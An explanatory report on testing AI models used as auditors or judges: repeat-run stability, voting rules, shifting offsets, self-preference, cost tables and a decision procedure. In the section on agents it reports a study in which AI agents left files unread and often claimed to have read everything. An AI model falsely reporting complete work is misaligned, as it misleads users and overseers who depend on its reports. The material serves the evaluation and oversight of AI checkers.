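Suppose an auditor catches 70 of 100 errors in a single run. If its misses are fixed, it misses the same 30 errors every time, however often someone resubmits the work. If each run instead has an independent 70% chance of catching any given error, the number that pass depends on the acceptance rule. When one acceptance in three attempts is enough, an error passes unless the auditor rejects it all three times. The chance of three rejections is 0.7³, or 0.343, so about 66 errors pass. Under a majority of three, an error passes only if the auditor accepts it at least twice. The chance of that is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 0.216, so about 22 errors pass.

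The same instability therefore more than doubles the missed errors when answers can be resubmitted, but cuts them by more than a quarter when a majority decides. False rejections also matter, and the table assumes that the auditor rejects 10% of the 900 right answers.

| Procedure | Errors accepted, fixed mistakes | Errors accepted, independent looks | Right answers rejected, fixed mistakes | Right answers rejected, independent looks |
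|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 30 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Three attempts, one acceptance is enough | 30 | 66 | 90 | 1 |
| Majority of three | 30 | 22 | 90 | 25 |
| All three looks must accept | 30 | 3 | 90 | 244 |

Real auditors usually lie between the two extremes. Suppose an auditor checks 100 errors and always accepts 20, always rejects 60, and accepts the other 20 half the time. A single run misses 30 errors on average. A majority vote over three runs also misses 30, because it still accepts each of the uncertain 20 half the time. If each error gets three attempts and needs only one acceptance to pass, 37 or 38 pass on average.

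To find out which case applies, the tester can collect five verdicts on each of the 100 wrong answers. An auditor with fixed misses will accept the same 30 answers all five times. An auditor whose verdicts are independent will accept almost no answers all five times, but about 83 at least once.

The chance that a rejection is correct also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. On a single look, the auditor in the example rejects 70 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so 56% of its rejections are mistakes. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, it would reject 14 wrong answers and 98 right ones, and 88% of its rejections would be mistakes. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a related effect, in which a second model confirmed a different share of an automatic checker's flags when the researchers switched from a representative sample to one with extra hard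 cases. A test set with a convenient mix of right and wrong answers works for measuring the two rates, but the tester has to recalculate the expected number of false alarms for the real mix.

### Fixed and shifting offsets

A user can correct a stable offset once, for example by moving the pass mark, but a single correction can't fix an offset that shifts. In the example with answers A to F, the offset was +1 in run 1 and −3 in run 2, an average of −1. Adding one point to every rating corrects the average but leaves run 1 two points too high and run 2 two points too low. With a pass mark of 6, only A, B and C should pass. After the correction, run 1 also accepts D and E, while run 2 rejects B and C.

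The tester can correct runs 1 and 2 by including some answers with known scores in each run and using them to estimate that run's offset. Subtracting 1 from the ratings in run 1 and adding 3 to those in run 2 makes the two runs identical, and both then accept exactly A, B and C. This method requires enough known answers in every run, and it is hard to apply when the auditor rates single answers as they arrive, because there is no batch with a common offset to estimate. It also doesn't fix run 3, which would accept B, D and F after its own correction.

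### Stable verdicts that are wrong

An auditor can be perfectly stable and still miss the same problems on every run, so high stability doesn't show that its verdicts are right. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested this in *Reliability without Validity*, using 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. For 16 of the judges, they measured both stability and position bias, which is a tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or because it comes second. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time.

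| Judge | Stability on repeated comparisons | Distance from choosing the first answer half the time | Kappa with correct verdicts on a harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 points | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 points | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.8 points | 0.84 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most stable judge in the study and one of the least accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as stable and among the best, so high stability did not show whether a judge was good or bad. Only Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had both a stability above 0.95 and a position bias above 10 points. An auditor that rates one answer at a time can't have a position bias, but any other fixed preference would be just as repeatable.

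Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement overstates how reliable a judge is. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same answer as people 85% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. The warning is sound, but chance agreement explains only part of this gap. At the paper's chance level of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The 85% excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, which would account for the rest of the gap.

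Correcting the offset would not make the two local judges in Tiwari's study suitable as auditors, even though they nearly always gave the same scores on repeated runs. LLaMA-3-8B's scores were 28 points away from the human average on a typical response. Subtracting its offset would probably remove much of that error, but the model would still be poor at telling good responses from bad. All 300 responses came from GPT-2, a very small model, so the judges might do better or worse on stronger responses.

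#### The consistency dilemma

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) report in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* that more self-consistent models make more mistakes. They call a model self-consistent when its checking agrees with its writing. In a typical test, the model writes something with a stated property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then judges in a separate request whether the text has that property. They ran 12 kinds of test on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

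The researchers then measured how often the same models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on medical exam questions. They estimate that a model scoring 0.3 higher on the consistency scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, has about 40% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

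The link between self-consistency and mistakes appears only in comparisons between models, and the sample was only ten models. Within a single model, self-consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes about that concept. The link also weakened substantially without one of the 12 tests, in which the model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it.

A more basic problem is that many of the tests count approval as consistency. A model that approves almost everything would look self-consistent, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated this tendency from the consistency they wanted to measure. If this tendency explains their result, the danger is lenient checking, much as it was with the judges of programming comments.

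They also measured how stable recent models are when they check their own work, which is rarely done. They repeated 200 of the tests five times with identical prompts, and 92.3% of the outcomes matched the most common one, a flip rate of about 8%.

#### Evidence in favour of consistency

Consistency tends to go with ability when the models differ widely. In *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025) had 24 models judge contests between pairs of chatbots on many questions. A judge counted as consistent if it usually preferred the same chatbot in a pair. This consistency correlated at 0.91 with the judge's own Elo score, a rating based on people's preferences between models' answers.

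Among the strongest judges, however, the correlation was only 0.12. The measure can help rule out weak models, but it can't be used to choose between good ones. It also differs from a tester's measure of stability because it compares verdicts on different questions. A judge has to detect that one chatbot's answers are better to prefer that chatbot throughout, but it can repeat a verdict on a single answer without detecting anything about its quality.

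### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between repeated runs is a sign that an answer may be wrong, even though agreement doesn't prove it right. This warning is most useful when the auditor is unstable. In the example with 1,000 answers, the user could ask for three verdicts on each answer and send every split verdict to a person. If the three verdicts are independent, only about 3 of the 100 errors are accepted all three times, but a person has to review 306 split verdicts, 243 of them on right answers. If the auditor makes the same mistakes on every run, no verdict is split and 30 errors pass without warning.

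How often errors go undetected in this way depends on the model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three OpenAI models, collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course who asked each question 50 times. In every comparison, agreement among the answers correlated positively with whether the most common answer was right, but the coefficients were only between 0.20 and 0.59.

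Low agreement was the weakest sign of error for GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases. The common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, only slightly below the model's 52% error rate over all the science questions. These figures imply an error rate of about 65% when agreement was lower. A person who reviewed only the lower-agreement cases would check 23% of the answers and catch 29% of the errors, which is barely better than choosing answers at random.

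A smaller test with newer models had a similar result. When at least eight of Claude Opus 4.7's ten answers to a question agreed, the common answer was wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the agreement also depended on the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content for only 56% of the questions.

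Disagreement worked better on the trivia questions that Meyer and colleagues used. They had each model answer every question three more times. DeepSeek Flash repeated its original mistake all three times for four of its nine errors, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for two of its eight. Checking every answer with any disagreement would therefore have caught five of DeepSeek Flash's errors and six of Claude Sonnet 5's. Agreement still had an AUROC of only 0.77 and 0.79, well below that of the models' confidence ratings, which also took fewer requests. Han and colleagues found that agreement did better than confidence ratings for some models on ultrasound cases, so both are worth trying in the pilot.

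Agreement is more useful for saving money. In a simulation, Ding stopped asking for more answers once the existing ones agreed, which cut the number of requests by 60% without raising the error rate.

### From rating its own work to auditing others

An auditor may check its own answers, another model's or a person's. Pandit and colleagues based their threshold of 0.70 on self-ratings alone, although their proposed auditor checks another model's work. A model that rates its own answers well could also rate another model's well, because both tasks require recognizing a right answer. But there are reasons to expect that it could rate another model's answers either better or worse than its own.

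A model may be better at catching other models' errors than its own, because it doesn't share the misunderstanding that caused them. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), all six models tested on questions about medical images accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, even after the researchers adjusted for how easily each model's errors were accepted in general. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also found that models tend to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from models in the same family. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from a checker in another family. The paper links the small gain from self-checking to the checking these models already do while solving a problem.

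A model may also find fewer errors in other models' work if those models are stronger, and this effect is easy to confuse with self-preference. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematical proofs, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both found the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini may therefore have done badly on its own solutions because their errors were hard to spot, rather than because it overlooks its own mistakes. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models, were the easiest for all three to find. Claude marked nearly every step correct and failed to find the errors in the stronger models' solutions.

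Using a different model therefore does not guarantee a better audit. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared ten ways of reviewing work, using a score that combines how many errors the reviewer finds with how many of its reports are correct. The best review by a second model scored 32.3% and a review without one scored 28.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two different reviewer models differed more, scoring 32.3% and 24.0%, but this difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons made. Different models can also make the same mistakes. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got one of Ding's science questions wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases, about twice as often as expected by chance.

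Another problem with choosing an auditor by comparing models' self-ratings is that a lower self-reported error rate may reflect a different way of counting claims. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) studied unsupported conclusions that 12 models drew about users. The models' self-audits were moderately good at showing which of their own responses contained the most unsupported claims, but they were misleading for comparing models. The models also divided their responses into claims very differently. GPT-5.5 listed about 34 claims per response where the independent judge found 12, while Qwen3-8B listed about 10 where the judge found 14.

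None of these studies shows how well the rank correlation of a model's self-ratings predicts its error detection on other work. The tester has to measure error detection itself, using wrong answers from the same sources the auditor will check. If the auditor will check several models, the tester should measure error detection separately for each. To find out whether a model is unusually likely to miss its own errors, the tester should also have a second auditor check the same answers. If both miss the same errors, those errors are probably hard to find.

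### Agents with and without a checker

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks, routinely report whether they have succeeded. These reports are a kind of self-rating, and their accuracy varies greatly with the task.

In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to prove 341 advanced mathematical results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At the end of each run, the model reported the problem as solved or unsolved. Of 2,969 recorded reports, 2,959 matched the official check. The other ten were all false claims of success.

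A high success rate can't explain this result. The agents failed in 1,369 of 3,069 runs, so claiming success every time would have been right in only 55% of them. The agents acknowledged more than 99% of their failures. This figure excludes another 100 runs with no recorded report, 98 of them from Claude Fable 5.

Unlike most auditors, the agents could check their proofs by running Lean before reporting. In most of the failed runs, the agent gave up and could see from Lean that the proof was unfinished. The reports were accurate because the agents passed on Lean's results, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well the same models could judge a proof by reading it.

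In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a checker. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or check a set of proofs. The researchers then checked each agent's action log to see which files it had opened. They leniently counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else.

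Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Their final reports on these incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

| Report on an incomplete review | Share | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to have read everything | 52.8% | 58% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% | 42% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% | 77% |

Agents that read every file missed 32% of the planted defects. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most, but their users knew the review was incomplete. Telling agents to delegate some of the work to other agents led to more complete reviews, but it did not make them report incomplete reviews more honestly.

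The contrast appears within a single model, Claude Opus 5. It reported correctly on all 341 Lean problems, including the 130 it failed to solve, but claimed to have read everything in 36 of its 61 incomplete file reviews. The comparison isn't exact, because the tasks and some of the surrounding software differed. Smyth and colleagues also designed their file collections to make a thorough review laborious, so their figures are not typical of all agent work.

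An agent's record of accurate reports on checkable work is no reason to trust its reports on work that can't be checked. Where an outside check exists, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests or a log of opened files, the system should use the check's result and ignore the agent's description of it.

### A decision procedure

Where no such check exists, the tester can decide in the following way.

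1. **Collect marked answers from the actual task.** Include at least 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, from the same writers and of the same type that the auditor will check, and spread them over as many problems as possible. If the auditor rejects 70 of 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval for its error detection runs from about 60% to 78%. To show that it misses fewer than 5% of errors, it would have to catch about 60 out of 60.
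2. **Fix the prompt and the pass mark** using a separate set of marked answers.
3. **Rate every answer in five separate runs**, set up as in the earlier protocol.
4. **Calculate error detection, the false rejection rate and the offset for each run.** Look at the worst run as well as the average, because a user may get a run like it.
5. **Calculate the flip rate, and count the wrong answers that the auditor accepts in all five runs.** More ratings can't catch those errors.
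6. **Set limits from the cost of mistakes**, then choose a procedure that meets them.

Norman and colleagues recommend a similar check for judges, with at least three repeats, and testing on at least two benchmarks of different kinds. A good score elsewhere can't replace a test on the actual task. In their results, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on one benchmark and twentieth on another.

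#### Setting limits from costs

Suppose every answer the auditor rejects goes to a person who checks it for $5 and is always right. The table gives the total cost for the 1,000 answers in the example, excluding the cost of the ratings, if the auditor's ratings are independent.

| Cost of one missed error | No checking | One rating | Majority of three | All three must accept | A person checks everything |
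|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2,000 | $1,400 | $950 | $1,760 | $5,000 |
| $200 | $20,000 | $6,800 | $4,840 | $2,250 | $5,000 |
| $2,000 | $200,000 | $60,800 | $43,700 | $7,110 | $5,000 |

For example, one rating misses 30 errors and sends 160 answers to a person. If a missed error costs $200 and each review costs $5, the total is 30 × $200 + 160 × $5, or $6,800.

The best procedure depends on how much a missed error costs. A majority vote is cheapest at $20, and requiring three acceptances is cheapest at $200. At $2,000, the user should not rely on this auditor at all.

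If the auditor's mistakes are fixed, repeats change nothing, and all three ways of using it cost the same as one rating. It is worth using only if a missed error costs between about $11 and $140. Below about $11, checking costs more than it saves, and above about $140, it is cheaper to have a person check everything. At $200, the auditor with independent ratings is worth using with repeats, but the one with fixed mistakes is not worth using, although both catch 70% of errors in a single rating.

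#### Making the choice

Most auditors have some fixed mistakes and some random ones, so the tester should calculate the costs from the recorded ratings instead of assuming either extreme. With five ratings of each answer, the tester can draw three at random, apply each rule and count the missed errors and false rejections. Repeating this many times gives the expected cost of each rule. The choice then follows from the results:

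| Result of the test | Decision |
|---|---|
| One rating meets the limits, even in the worst run | Use the auditor with one rating per answer |
| One rating fails, but a vote or a rule requiring several acceptances meets the limits | Use it with repeats, and count every rating |
| The offset shifts between runs, but the order of the answers is steady and correct | Use it only in batches, with known answers in each |
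| No rule meets the limits, or too many errors pass in all five runs | Reject it, and use an outside check, another auditor or a person |

Whichever rule the user adopts, the system has to stop anyone from repeatedly resubmitting an unchanged answer until it passes. A resubmitted answer should keep its earlier verdicts, and a new verdict should count only if the answer has really changed.

After the auditor goes into use, people should still mark a random sample of the answers it accepts. Rejected answers get a second look anyway, but without this check nobody would notice the wrong answers the auditor accepted. On a single look, the auditor in the example accepts 840 answers, of which 30 (3.6%) are wrong, so a random sample of 100 accepted answers should contain three or four errors. If it contains ten, something has probably changed, and the user should stop relying on the auditor until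 the tester has repeated the test.
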